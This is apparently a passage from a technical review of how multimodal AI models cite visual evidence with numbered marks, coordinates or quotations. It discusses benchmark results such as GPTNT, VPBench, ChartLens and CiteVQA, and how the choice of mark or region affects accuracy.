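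Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of matching GPT-4V's descriptions to elements on the page. In the version with marks, a ranking model picked the 50 most likely elements and split them into groups of 17. Software drew a box around each element in a group, with a number at the bottom left, and GPT-4V had to give the number of the intended element. Another version offered the same elements as a multiple-choice list, using text from the page's code. As a reference, people read GPT-4V's descriptions and identified the intended elements.

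When people matched GPT-4V's descriptions to elements on the page, the agent completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites, so the model often chose the right action and described it clearly enough for a person to follow. With marks, it frequently described the right element but gave the number of a different one. The text list did up to 10% better than marks but still fell 20% to 30% short of human matching.

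A reader checking an answer could face the same mismatch, and a sound answer will seem unsupported if they look only at the highlighted region. The text list is rarely an alternative outside the web, because a photograph has no underlying code that lists its parts.

*VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks that depend on images, reports more favourable results for marks. It found that an agent using them had a simpler set of actions to choose from and did better on visually complex sites. This is compatible with SeeAct's marks doing worse than a text list at one step of the process, because a score for complete tasks also reflects planning and understanding of the page, and doesn't show how often the agent picked a wrong number.

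A program that has only a screenshot needs another tool to find the elements first. Frisoni and colleagues cite OmniParser, a 2024 system that breaks a screenshot into elements and labels each by type.

### Marks and coordinates in newer models

Developers have since trained many models to give points or boxes directly, which might make marks unnecessary. Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPTNT* with screenshots from the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. In the game, one player sees a bomb covered in puzzles and another has the manual for defusing it. The researchers wrote 665 short instructions, such as "Click on the green button", and asked five models to respond with either a mark or coordinates. They used letters as marks because many of the puzzles contain numbers.

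| Model | Correct with marks | Correct with coordinates | Invented marks during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 44.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 76.8% | 49.4% | 11.4% |
| InternVL 3.5 (38B) | 53.7% | 29.6% | 28.4% |

The last column gives the share of attempted moves in complete games in which the model named a mark that wasn't there. Software can reject such moves, and the three commercial models almost never made them.

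Every model did better with marks than with coordinates, by 15 points for Gemini 3 Flash and by 24 or more for the others. With coordinates, GPT-5.2 scored close to zero on almost every puzzle. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to weak spatial grounding, but a failure that uniform might also come from a mismatch in scale, for instance if the model gave positions on a resized copy of the screenshot. The results for Gemini 3 Flash are easier to interpret, because its errors with coordinates were concentrated on three puzzles with thin wires, where a click that is slightly off misses the target.

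On one puzzle, "Who's on First", every model except GPT-5.2 did better with coordinates than with marks. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right button 96.3% of the time with coordinates and 53.7% with marks. Using letters as marks may have avoided confusion on the puzzles with numbers, but the buttons in this puzzle have words printed on them, so the added letters may have caused confusion.

InternVL 3.5 sometimes mistook the marks for part of the bomb. Given a puzzle with a five-column display, it described a grid of colourful buttons lettered A to K. Its partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, replied that nothing in the manual matched.

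In these tests, some models from late 2025 and early 2026 still gained a good deal from marks, at least under favourable conditions. The researchers labelled every control, so none could be missed, and all the screenshots came from one game. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and newer versions have since replaced all three commercial models. A model that is better at pointing could gain nothing from marks or, like LLaVA-Grounding, do worse with them.

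Plain marks have helped less on general questions about photographs. Frisoni and colleagues tested three small open models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LlamaV-o1, on 1,000 images from each of four datasets. Marks lowered the accuracy of all three on the general questions in VQAv1, and Qwen2.5-VL dropped from 77.7% to 65.4%. All three improved on GQA, which requires multi-step spatial reasoning, but by less than 2 percentage points.

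Their own method, Graph-of-Mark, adds arrows between the marked objects. Detectors find the objects, another model estimates how far each is from the camera, and a program works out relations such as "above" or "in front of". The program filters out objects and relations that have little to do with the question and draws the rest on the image, with or without the name of the relation beside each arrow. The best version beat the unmarked image for every model on all three question-answering datasets. Frisoni and colleagues put the largest gain at 11 points, but the largest in their table is 12, for Gemma 3 on VQAv2 (59.9% to 71.9%).

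The arrows in Graph-of-Mark can reveal the answer to a question. When asked whether a potted plant was below an oven, Qwen2.5-VL with plain marks identified the plant as number 16 and wrongly said that it was below. With Graph-of-Mark it answered correctly, but an arrow labelled "above" nearly states the answer. The model might have read the arrow without comparing the two objects, in which case its answer would be only as reliable as the program that drew the arrow.

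Reading the labels can't account for the whole gain, because Gemma 3 reached 70.2% on VQAv2 with numbered objects and unlabeled arrows. Frisoni and colleagues found that models tended to ignore the direction of such arrows. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the filtering, which leaves fewer marks to confuse the model. In one example, a potted plant was number 16 under plain marks and number 4 in a Graph-of-Mark version.

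The fourth dataset, RefCOCOg, tested whether the models could choose the right mark. They scored about 55% with plain marks and between 56% and 58% with the best Graph-of-Mark version. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4V's 86.4% because Frisoni and colleagues required an IoU of at least 0.9. Under that rule, a model can choose the right mark and still fail because the detector drew a loose box. The models also had no option to answer with coordinates, so the experiment can't show whether they needed marks to locate the object.

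### What a correct choice leaves untested

In most of these tests, the question specifies one region, such as the laptop behind the beer bottle, and the model only has to find it and give its number. A model that cites evidence for its own answer must also decide which regions matter, and there may be several. Each additional mark adds a chance of error. If a model chose each mark correctly 86.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get three marks in a row right 64% of the time.

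Zhang and colleagues came closer to that situation by asking models to describe photographs in detail and link each object they mentioned to a region. With marks, 73.5% of GPT-4V's links were correct, and it correctly mentioned and linked 55.1% of the objects that annotators had boxed. The first figure may be too low, because links to objects that the annotators had skipped counted as errors, but it still suggests that GPT-4V was less reliable when it had to choose what to mention as well as where to point.

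In the bomb game's maze puzzle, models could find a control but seldom worked out which one they needed. The puzzle has a few well-separated controls, and all five models chose the right one every time when an instruction told them which to press. When pairs of copies of the same model had to solve the maze themselves, with the clock stopped while they thought, they succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts.

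Even a perfect score on these tests would establish only the first of the four claims in "The answer is B, see mark 7", which is that the model used the number the software had assigned to the region. It would not establish whether the answer depended on that region.

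## Experiments that change the marks, and where labels fail

A model that understands a photograph should give the same answer whether the mark on a chair is red or blue. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) changed only the marks, keeping the images and questions the same, and found that the answers of the nine models they tested often changed.

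### Sixteen ways to draw the same mark

The experiment used two tasks. In relative depth, two points in a photograph are labeled A and B, and the model chooses the one closer to the camera. In point matching, a mark in one image is on part of an object, such as a cat's left ear, and the model chooses the mark on the same part in a second image. Both tasks come from BLINK, an earlier benchmark with only about 100 questions per task, so Feng and colleagues also built VPBench, which has 35,088 annotated images from two larger datasets.

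The default mark was a small red circle with its label above it. The 16 alternatives changed the circle's colour, shape or size, or the label's position, size or characters. Accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 21% depending on the style of the mark.

To check that a difference came from the mark and not from the luck of which questions were in the test, they used a paired bootstrap:

1. From a test set of N questions, draw N at random, allowing repeats.
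2. Compute the model's accuracy on those questions with the default mark and with the alternative, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat many times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the change of mark had a statistically significant effect.

Testing both kinds of mark on the same questions keeps differences in question difficulty from adding noise to the comparison. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly with red marks. With blue marks, 40 of those answers become wrong and 10 wrong answers become right, so the model gets 570 correct. Comparing the results question by question gives an estimated loss of about 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the range would be about −1.3 to 7.3, and the difference could be due to chance.

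No marker style was best for every model, and every model had at least one style that gave significantly different results from the default. On VPBench's point-matching task, smaller label text cut Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 57.9% to 40.8% and InternVL3-8B's from 36.9% to 26.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 65.0% to 66.9%. Changes to the label text generally had the largest effects on this task. Colour mattered less, though blue circles lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 4 points.

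Changing the marks also changed the models' rankings, but some of those changes depended on very few answers. On BLINK's depth task, InternVL3-8B fell from fourth to eighth when squares replaced circles, and rose to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the label text was larger. All the scores are multiples of 1/85, which suggests the test had 85 questions. If so, InternVL3-8B got 11 fewer answers right with squares, but it rose to third by getting only one more right while Gemini 2.5 Pro got one fewer. Rankings were steadier on the larger point-matching set, where the two Gemini models held the top two places under every style.

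When Feng and colleagues saved the images at several JPEG quality settings that people can hardly tell apart, the models' ranking on BLINK's depth task changed considerably. On MME, a benchmark of general questions without marks, only one pair of models swapped places. Feng and colleagues recommend fixing the compression setting, averaging results over several styles of mark, and publishing clean images with the marks' coordinates so that others can redraw them.

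Some tasks seem less sensitive to how the marks look. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o divided images into labelled areas about equally well whether curves, rectangles or points marked the regions. GPT-4o also received crops of the image in that experiment and did much worse without them, so the crops may have made the marks' appearance less important.

In all these experiments, the researchers placed the marks and asked about the marked places. The models never had to choose evidence for an answer, so 21% isn't an error rate for citations. But a model that cites a mark also has to connect a label with a place, and the results show that even text size can disturb that connection. A user can test a citation by redrawing the marks in another style and asking again. If the model now cites a different region, the original citation deserves less trust. If it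 cites the same region, the citation is stable, but the model may still have chosen it after settling on the answer.

### How much of the error comes from the regions

When an answer points to the wrong place, the fault may lie with the software that found the regions or with the model that chose among them. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, separate the two for systems in which a detector proposes boxes and a second component picks one:

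accuracy = (1 − ε_cov)(1 − ε_sel)

Here ε_cov is the share of described objects that no proposed box covers with an IoU of at least 0.5, and ε_sel is the share of covered objects for which the system picks a wrong box. Their detector proposed 300 boxes per image, which covered at least 99.8% of the objects in RefCOCOg and two related datasets. Their simplest selector was right about 79% of the time on RefCOCOg, so nearly all its errors came from picking a wrong box.

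The selectors that Ma and colleagues tested are small trained networks that compare the question with each box and don't read drawn labels. Set-of-Marks prompting relies on drawn labels, and a photograph with 300 numbers on it would be illegible. It therefore has to use fewer regions, so missed objects are likely to matter more.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the regions mattered by replacing MaskDINO's outlines on RefCOCOg with human annotators' outlines, so that GPT-4V only had to choose the right number. The mean IoU between the region it chose and the correct one rose from 75.6 to 90.1 out of 100. MaskDINO's outlines therefore accounted for 14.5 of the 24.4 points GPT-4V had originally lost.

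Much of that 14.5-point difference probably comes from loose outlines rather than missed objects. With MaskDINO's regions, GPT-4V had already passed the more lenient box test on 86.4% of the same objects. With perfect outlines it scored 90.1, so it probably chose correctly about 90% of the time, only about 4 points more. The comparison is rough because one test scores boxes and the other scores outlines. But a reader can follow a citation to an object even if its outline is ragged, so MaskDINO's regions probably harmed citations less than the 14.5 points suggest.

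The annotators' outlines also had an unfair advantage because they were used as both the marks and the answer key, so even a bad outline would match itself perfectly. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) found outlines in RefCOCOg and its related datasets that include irrelevant areas or follow an object's edges poorly. MaskDINO may have lost points because its outlines differed from some of these.

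In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues added a box to each number and shaded region but kept the regions the same. GPT-4V's accuracy at matching phrases to regions on Flickr30K rose from 84.4% to 89.2%. The box must therefore have helped GPT-4V use the marks, perhaps by showing more clearly how far each region extends. If both versions used all 274 phrases, the gain is about 13 phrases. Yang and colleagues call the improvement significant, but they don't report which answers changed, so a paired test is impossible, and an unpaired test can't rule out chance.

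### Labels that end up with the wrong object

Yang and colleagues show a photograph of a person wearing a backpack, with a separate mark on each. When they asked which mark was the person, GPT-4V gave the backpack's, which sits on the person's upper body. In another photograph, grass fills the background and its mark lands on a person standing in it, which the placement procedure is meant to prevent. In both cases the software links each number to the right region, but a viewer could match a number to the wrong object. They don't report how often such errors occur.

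*TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) measured a similar error with printed labels on contour plots, in which each line joins points of equal value. The model had to say whether point A was higher or lower than its surroundings. Only two lines were labelled, each with its value printed on the line itself. In half of the plots, the number nearest A belonged to the innermost labelled line around A. In the other half, it belonged to the other labelled line, farther out, so a model that assumed the nearest number belonged to A's own line would give the wrong answer.

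| Model | Correct when the nearest label is A's own | Correct when it belongs to the next line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-6 Luna's 21% means it usually followed the wrong label. Two of the researchers took a blind test on 90 of the items, including some from other charts and maps, and got 107 of 108 answers right. Misreading the digits doesn't explain the models' errors, because in seven of the eight open models that allowed a comparison, accuracy still dropped on plots whose two values the model had copied correctly.

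These figures won't apply directly to marks, because a contour label sits on a thin line, while a mark usually sits inside its region. But the error also appeared on scatter plots with a printed name for each group of points. All seven models tested did worse when the nearest name belonged to another group.

Kawakatsu and colleagues tried 11 remedies that need no training. They told the models that a number gives the value of the line it sits on, showed them worked examples, and gave some of them a tool that returned the correct value. None of this removed the drop in accuracy in any open model. A magnified crop raised accuracy on the harder plots to 99% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 93% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 81% for Claude Opus 5.5. Moving the misleading label farther from A also helped. The accuracy of Qwen3.8 27B rose from 20% to 62% as that label went from half to one and a half times as far from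 A as the correct label. For marks, it is therefore probably better to keep each label clear of other objects and enlarge the area in question than to change the instructions.

Marks can also confuse a model when they look like part of the picture, as numbers do on a sheet of arithmetic. Yang and colleagues don't measure how often this misleads GPT-4V. The closest evidence comes from the bomb-game puzzle with words on its buttons, where most models did worse with lettered marks than with coordinates.

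### Missing, coarse and fragmented regions

If the software finds no region for an object, the model can't cite that object. In the picture with 36 markers, a detector found only nine, so ε_cov is 0.75. Even a model that always chose the right number could cite only a quarter of the markers. Frisoni and colleagues reduce the problem by merging the results of three detectors with different strengths.

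The model could also be allowed to write box coordinates when no mark fits. Ma and colleagues tested their selectors on photographs in which most objects belonged to categories absent from the selectors' training data. The selectors were right only 19% to 28% of the time, while the Qwen models they were built on scored about 80% when writing coordinates. Better detection didn't close the gap, so the selectors had failed to recognise objects that the underlying models could locate. A model reading drawn marks might not have the same weakness, but the result shows why it is useful to have an alternative to a fixed list of regions.

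A region can also be too large or too small. If a whole game controller has one number, the reader can't tell from it which button matters. If one man is split into three numbered regions, a model citing him may leave one out. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how region size affects accuracy.

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* used superpixels, which are small patches of similar pixels that need not match whole objects. A brown patch is hard to interpret unless the model can see that it belongs to a table, and the paper's crops partly addressed this by showing the surrounding context. One could also number the regions at two levels, with 7 for the man and 7a for his arm, so that the model can cite either.

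Some things are hard to outline at any level of detail. *LLMSeg* (2026) describes a system in which a multimodal model traces objects with smooth closed curves. The system failed on retinal blood vessels, which are too thin, and did poorly on shapeless backgrounds in street scenes. When the visual evidence for an answer is of this kind, a box around the area may be more useful than an outline.

### Small details and crowded pictures

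A label can hide the object it marks. In their traffic scenes, Wang and colleagues shift the label slightly when an object's box encloses fewer than 1,600 pixels, the area of a 40-by-40 square. This keeps the object visible but puts the label closer to its neighbours, and the contour plots show how easily a model can attach a label to the wrong object. A crop of the area with room for the label beside the object avoids both problems.

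In *GroundingME*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of hard-to-find objects. They normally drew a red box around an object and had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe it. In very large photographs, some of the boxes were too small for this to work, so they first cropped the photographs to those objects.

Labels can also become illegible before the model receives them, because online services often shrink large images. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) estimates that, at default settings, models read text smaller than 10 to 13 pixels less than half the time on a photograph about 8,000 pixels wide. Models would probably read marks of that size no better. The software should shrink the image first and then draw the labels at a size the model can read.

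Shrinking the photograph still loses its small details. Sending the photograph as up to nine separate tiles raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini models on questions about small objects by 11.1 to 14.5 points. A two-step zoom scored at most 2.5 points lower than the tiles, and sometimes higher, with about 40% as many image tokens. If the tiles or crops carry marks, each object needs to keep the same number in all of them, or a program can't tell which region the answer cites.

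In crowded pictures, every added mark covers more pixels and adds another number the model could wrongly choose. Frisoni and colleagues found that Graph-of-Mark, which draws arrows between objects, worked best with 3 to 10 objects and 4 to 16 relations. Marks beyond that reduced the benefit. Plain numbers take up less space than arrows, so a picture can probably hold more of them before the benefit shrinks.

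Graph-of-Mark filters its marks by relevance to the question. This makes the picture clearer, but a program then decides what the model can cite. If the question is why a dog is barking and the program keeps only the dog's mark, the model can't cite the cat on the wall.

### Answers without a single region to cite

An answer such as "there is no bicycle in this photograph" depends on the whole image. The model has no bicycle to point to, but a prompt that demands a mark's number pushes it to give one anyway. Li and colleagues tested this kind of absence in *GroundingME* with 201 descriptions that each contain a subtle error and match nothing in the picture. With their reasoning modes off, most of the 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 0% on these descriptions because they gave a box for an object that wasn't there.

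Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on a dataset that included descriptions with no matching object raised its score on these items from 0% to 27.9%. Letting models reason before answering also led to some correct rejections.

Changes to the prompt take less work. The prompts in *LLMSeg* let the model return an empty list, so it doesn't have to invent an object when it finds none. Ma and colleagues trained a separate component to detect absent objects, but asking the multimodal model a yes-or-no question about whether the object was there worked better on every public benchmark they tried. A program could ask that question first and request marks only if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the model could still cite the place where the object would be expected, such as an empty bicycle rack, so the reader knows where to look.

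An answer about a relation needs to cite at least two regions. If a model says that a cup is to the left of a plate and cites both numbers, the reader can compare their positions. But plain numbers may not help the model make the comparison. On VQAv2, which has many kinds of question, Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.8% without marks and 68.6% with them, and Frisoni and colleagues report that with plain marks the model often referred to the wrong regions. Adding arrows between the numbered objects raised its score to 76.4%, and labelling the arrows with the relation raised it to 80.1%, although a labelled arrow can contain the answer.

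Other answers depend on every object of a certain kind. The model in *Conversational Image Segmentation* sometimes selected only one of several correct objects, for instance when asked for all signs pointing diagonally upward. If a model answers "four" and cites one sign, the citation is relevant, but the reader can't use it to check the count. The prompt should ask the model to cite every region it counted. A program can then also compare the number of marks with the answer.

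Questions about a whole scene are the hardest to tie to labelled regions. The evidence that a photograph was taken in winter might be bare branches, heavy coats and low sunlight, spread over a dozen regions. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested such questions. One could reserve a label in the margin for "the whole picture" and ask the model to add the two or three regions that best support its answer. The reader would then know that the cited regions are only part of the evidence.

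### Whether the marks change the answer

Marks can alter the answer they are meant to explain. SelfMark predicts its own marks and processes them as visual features. When Liu and colleagues removed these marks at the moment of answering, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 13.0% on tracing lines and by 16.1 points on spatial planning. SelfMark had learned to answer with marks present, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Perfect marks raised accuracy on both tasks above 99%, which shows that errors in the predicted marks led to errors in the answers.

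An experiment with pictures of text shows how much emphasis alone can do. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave models two passages that supported different answers, one as ordinary text and the other as an image of text. They counted a model as following a passage if it gave that passage's answer on all three attempts, and measured the balance between the two:

G = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

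If a model follows the image on 30% of questions and the text on 50%, G is −25.

They then changed the colours in the image but not the words. Printing the whole passage in red or on a yellow background made little difference to G. Applying the same colours to only the words that contained the answer made a much larger difference. Highlighting therefore changed which source the models followed, although it added no evidence to either. Lee and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the effect of emphasis, because highlighting the answer requires already knowing it.

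The experiment didn't use numbered marks. A full set of marks is more like colouring the whole passage, since every region gets one. The risk is greater when a program marks only the few regions it selects as relevant, or when one label stands out, as the thickened box outlines did in the test by Balasubramanian and colleagues. Drawing all the marks in the same style reduces this risk.

A user can check whether the marks influenced an answer by asking the same question about the unmarked image. Models sometimes vary between runs, so it helps to repeat both versions a few times. If the answers consistently differ between versions, the marks have changed the answer, which may have made it better or worse. The user can also get the answer from the unmarked image and add the marks only when asking for evidence. The marks then can't affect the answer, but the citation becomes post-hoc.

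## Benchmarks of cited evidence in charts and documents

ChartLens, a system by Suri and colleagues, has GPT-4o check an existing answer against a chart with numbered marks and name the marks that support it. This is the most direct use of marks for checking answers. The accompanying benchmark scores the cited marks against evidence chosen in advance.

### Marks that support a chart answer

To find bars, the software discards shapes whose size or outline doesn't fit a bar. Some grid lines and labels can still pass this filter, so the software samples points inside each remaining candidate and gives them to SAM, which draws a firm outline around a bar but only a weak one around a grid line. For line charts, a separate model, LineFormer, traces each line, even where lines cross. The software then divides the line and marks it. GPT-4o names two marked points on the line, and the box between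 them is the citation.

The ChartVA-Eval benchmark has 1,244 questions in three parts. The AITQA part uses charts that a program drew from airlines' financial filings, and each answer has exactly one supporting element. PlotQA's charts are also computer-drawn, but each answer has 2.4 supporting elements on average and as many as 12. ChartQA's charts come from publishers such as the Pew Research Center and the OECD. For PlotQA and ChartQA, GPT-4o proposed the supporting elements from the data behind each chart, and three graduate students checked and corrected its choices.

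For comparison, Suri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write box coordinates for the supporting elements on the unmarked chart. They scored both methods by precision (the share of cited elements that were right), recall (the share of the right elements that were cited) and F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Bar charts | Precision with marks | Recall with marks | F1 with marks | F1 with coordinates |
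|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITQA | 79.86 | 61.17 | 69.28 | 22.77 |
| PlotQA | 35.38 | 33.94 | 34.65 | 3.30 |
| ChartQA | 74.51 | 56.30 | 64.14 | 7.75 |

On pie charts, which only ChartQA has, F1 was 48.56 with marks and 7.17 with coordinates.

On all three parts, ChartLens left out supporting bars more often than it named wrong ones, though the difference was small on PlotQA. Some of the missing bars may never have received a usable mark, since Suri and colleagues list segmentation errors among the system's limitations. ChartLens probably scored much lower on PlotQA because the lists of evidence there are longer, and each extra bar is another chance for error.

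### What the 0.9 threshold rewards

The gap between marks and coordinates is very large, but an unknown part of it is due to the scoring rule. A cited region counts only if its IoU with the reference region is at least 0.9, so a box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than about 5% of its width.

This rule favours marks, because their outlines come from segmentation software that usually follows a bar's edges closely, whereas GPT-4o has to place all four edges of its own boxes to within a few pixels. A reader could easily recognise the bar from a box that was 10% off, but the benchmark scores that box no higher than one around the chart's title. Suri and colleagues didn't rescore the boxes at a looser threshold or move each box to the nearest bar, so we can't tell from their results how often GPT-4o chose the right bar but drew its box imprecisely. The prompts also differed.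 The one for marks included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, while Suri and colleagues describe the one for coordinates as zero-shot, meaning it had no examples.

The line charts give some idea of the results without the strict rule. A point counted as found if it fell anywhere inside a cited box, and the share of the chart that the boxes covered was measured separately. On AITQA, GPT-4o's own boxes covered 1.94% of the chart and contained 18.28% of the points, while ChartLens's boxes covered 1.25% and contained 59.14%. On PlotQA, GPT-4o's boxes covered 8.63% of the chart and contained 6.79% of the points, roughly what randomly placed boxes of that size would contain. GPT-4o's coordinates were therefore often in the wrong place altogether, and marks helped put the boxes in the right place as well as make their edges more precise.

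The area measure is needed because a system can find every point by citing the whole chart. LISA, a segmentation model that takes written instructions, found 94.62% of AITQA's points, but its regions covered 63.18% of the chart.

These citations are added after the answer is given, so even a perfect score would not show how the answer was produced. The answers in ChartVA-Eval came with the datasets, so the citations cannot reflect how a model reached them.

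The citation can help a reader catch a wrong answer. GPT-4o's check of the answer against the chart should help more, but Suri and colleagues don't report how often that check caught an error.

### Answers and citations scored together

In a long report, unlike a single chart, the evidence for an answer may be on any of dozens of pages. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files in English and Chinese, averaging 41 pages each. The models had to support each part of an answer with a page number and the coordinates of a box around a complete paragraph, table, figure or note. The pages have no drawn marks, but the models face the same problem of answering and pointing to the evidence.

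To build the benchmark, Ma and colleagues had AI agents, running on models such as Gemini 3 Flash, gather related elements from each parsed document. Models then wrote a question and answer from those elements. The researchers hid the elements one at a time from a strong model and labelled an element crucial if the model could no longer answer without it. They dropped questions with no crucial element and questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without any document. Experts audited 200 items and graded the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

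The main score, Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA), gives each response a 1 or a 0:

SAA = 1 if Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Rec ≥ 0.6), otherwise 0

A judge model grades the answer (Ans) and the relevance of the cited regions (Rel) from 0 to 5. Recall (Rec) is the share of crucial elements that match a cited box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The relevance grade gives a response a second way to pass, which matters because a document may state the same fact in several places.

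One question asks for the hourly rates of a technical lead and a programmer in each of the five one-year extensions that a contract allows. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed all ten rates and cited the table that contains them. GPT-5.4 listed the same ten rates but drew its box around a different pricing table, which gives $145 for the first year instead of the $170 in its answer. Both answers received full marks, but only Gemini's response passed.

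Ma and colleagues call this failure attribution hallucination. It was common, as the scores for six of the models show:

| Model | Answer grade (out of 100) | Recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

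The first column is an average grade rescaled to 100, not the percentage of correct answers, so subtracting SAA from it doesn't give a rate of attribution hallucination. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus have almost equal grades and SAA scores 58 points apart, so a reader who saw only their answers couldn't tell which model's citations to trust.

Ma and colleagues sorted the failed responses by cause. Only 1% to 5% had a box that reached the right element but fitted it poorly. Between 35% and 52% had a correct answer but cited the wrong page or the wrong element, and most of the rest had a wrong answer. The wrong-page group includes responses with no box at all, so some of those failures came from not following the format.

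A model can cite the right page without locating the evidence on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 90.3% of the pages with crucial evidence, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its boxes matched only 27.4% of the crucial elements.

Some of the difference between commercial and open models may come from the inputs they received. The Gemini models received the original PDF files and the GPT models received full-resolution pages, while most open models received pages shrunk to about 1,000 pixels on a side. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer grade fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, so lower resolution evidently harms pointing more than answering. The Gemini models may also have benefited slightly because a Gemini model helped select the reference evidence. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since these tests.

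Ma and colleagues suggest that citing well may help a model answer well. They found that models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher when given only the pages with the evidence. But the models also had less to read, which would help whether or not they cited anything. Answers also tended to be better where the citations were better, though easy questions could explain why both were better.

### Quotations in place of coordinates

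If a model answers correctly but draws its box in the wrong place, it may not know where the evidence is, or it may know and be unable to express it in coordinates. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tried to separate the two. They took 719 single-document questions from CiteVQA whose source files they could verify and gave them to six open models. Each model answered every question under two prompts. One was CiteVQA's own prompt for coordinates. The other asked for verbatim quotations, which software then matched to regions of the page:

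1. A layout parser divides every page into regions, such as paragraphs, tables, figures and captions. The median document has 388.
2. The model answers and quotes its evidence. It cites a table or figure by quoting a cell, caption or note.
3. A second model, the retriever, turns each quotation and a picture of each region into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity.
4. The software pairs quotations with regions so that the total similarity is as high as possible and no two quotations share a region. The chosen regions become the citation.

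The software searches the whole document and ignores any page number the model gives, because the models' page numbers were unreliable.

Liu and colleagues measured attribution hallucination as the share of good answers that fail CiteVQA's combined test:

AH = P(SAA = 0 | Ans ≥ 4)

With coordinates, AH was between 82% and 97% for the six models, and recall was at most 8.1%. With quotations, AH fell to between 39% and 65%, and recall rose to between 25.9% and 46.9%. About 82 of every 100 good answers from Qwen3.5-27B lacked proper evidence with coordinates, compared with about 40 with quotations. Five of the models answered about equally well either way. The sixth, Qwen3-VL-8B, lost 6.2 points with quotations, mostly on questions that needed arithmetic.

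As in ChartLens, one condition took its outlines from software. The judge is also instructed to lower the grade for a crop that cuts off text or includes too much, which gives tidy regions an advantage. But the coordinates did poorly even under a lenient overlap rule. Qwen3-VL-8B's boxes were on the right page for 30.7% of the evidence, but only 5.8% of the evidence overlapped a box with an IoU of 0.1 or more.

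Some models rarely used the coordinate format. Qwen3-VL-30B gave a readable box in only 33.1% of its responses when asked for boxes. In most of the others, it answered the question and then described where the evidence was by page number, section title or table name. The scoring program couldn't use these descriptions, though a person could have followed them.

### How much the parser and retriever contribute

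The quotation prompt came with a parser and a retriever that the coordinate prompt lacked, so the model's quotations may not explain all of its advantage. Liu and colleagues ran several controls, measuring recall on all 719 questions. Some figures therefore differ slightly from those above, which leave out responses that the judge failed to grade.

| Model | Coordinates | Boxes moved to a parsed region | Retrieval from question | Retrieval from question and answer | Retrieval from quotations |
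|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

Moving each box to the parser region it overlapped most gave it that region's neat outline, the control that the ChartLens experiment lacks. Recall improved but stayed between 5.0% and 23.5%, because a box on the wrong page, or in the wrong part of the right page, moves to a wrong region.

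In retrieval from the question alone, the software ignored the model's quotations, looked for regions similar to the question, and returned as many as the model had cited. This found 22.7% to 29.1% of the evidence, far more than any model found with coordinates. Using the quotations added only 0.8 points for Gemma-3-12B and 2.5 for Qwen3.5-9B, but about 7 for Qwen3-VL-30B and 13 to 19 for the other three models. So the parser and retriever account for most of the improvement in four of the six models and about half in the other two.

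Adding the model's answer to the question raised recall to between 32.5% and 42.8%, which for three of the models was higher than with their own quotations. Liu and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models' language contains information about location. Quotations are still useful because they often led to different regions than the answers did. Using whichever method did better on each question raises average recall across the six models and a specially trained seventh to 51.9%, from 40.8% with the question and answer.

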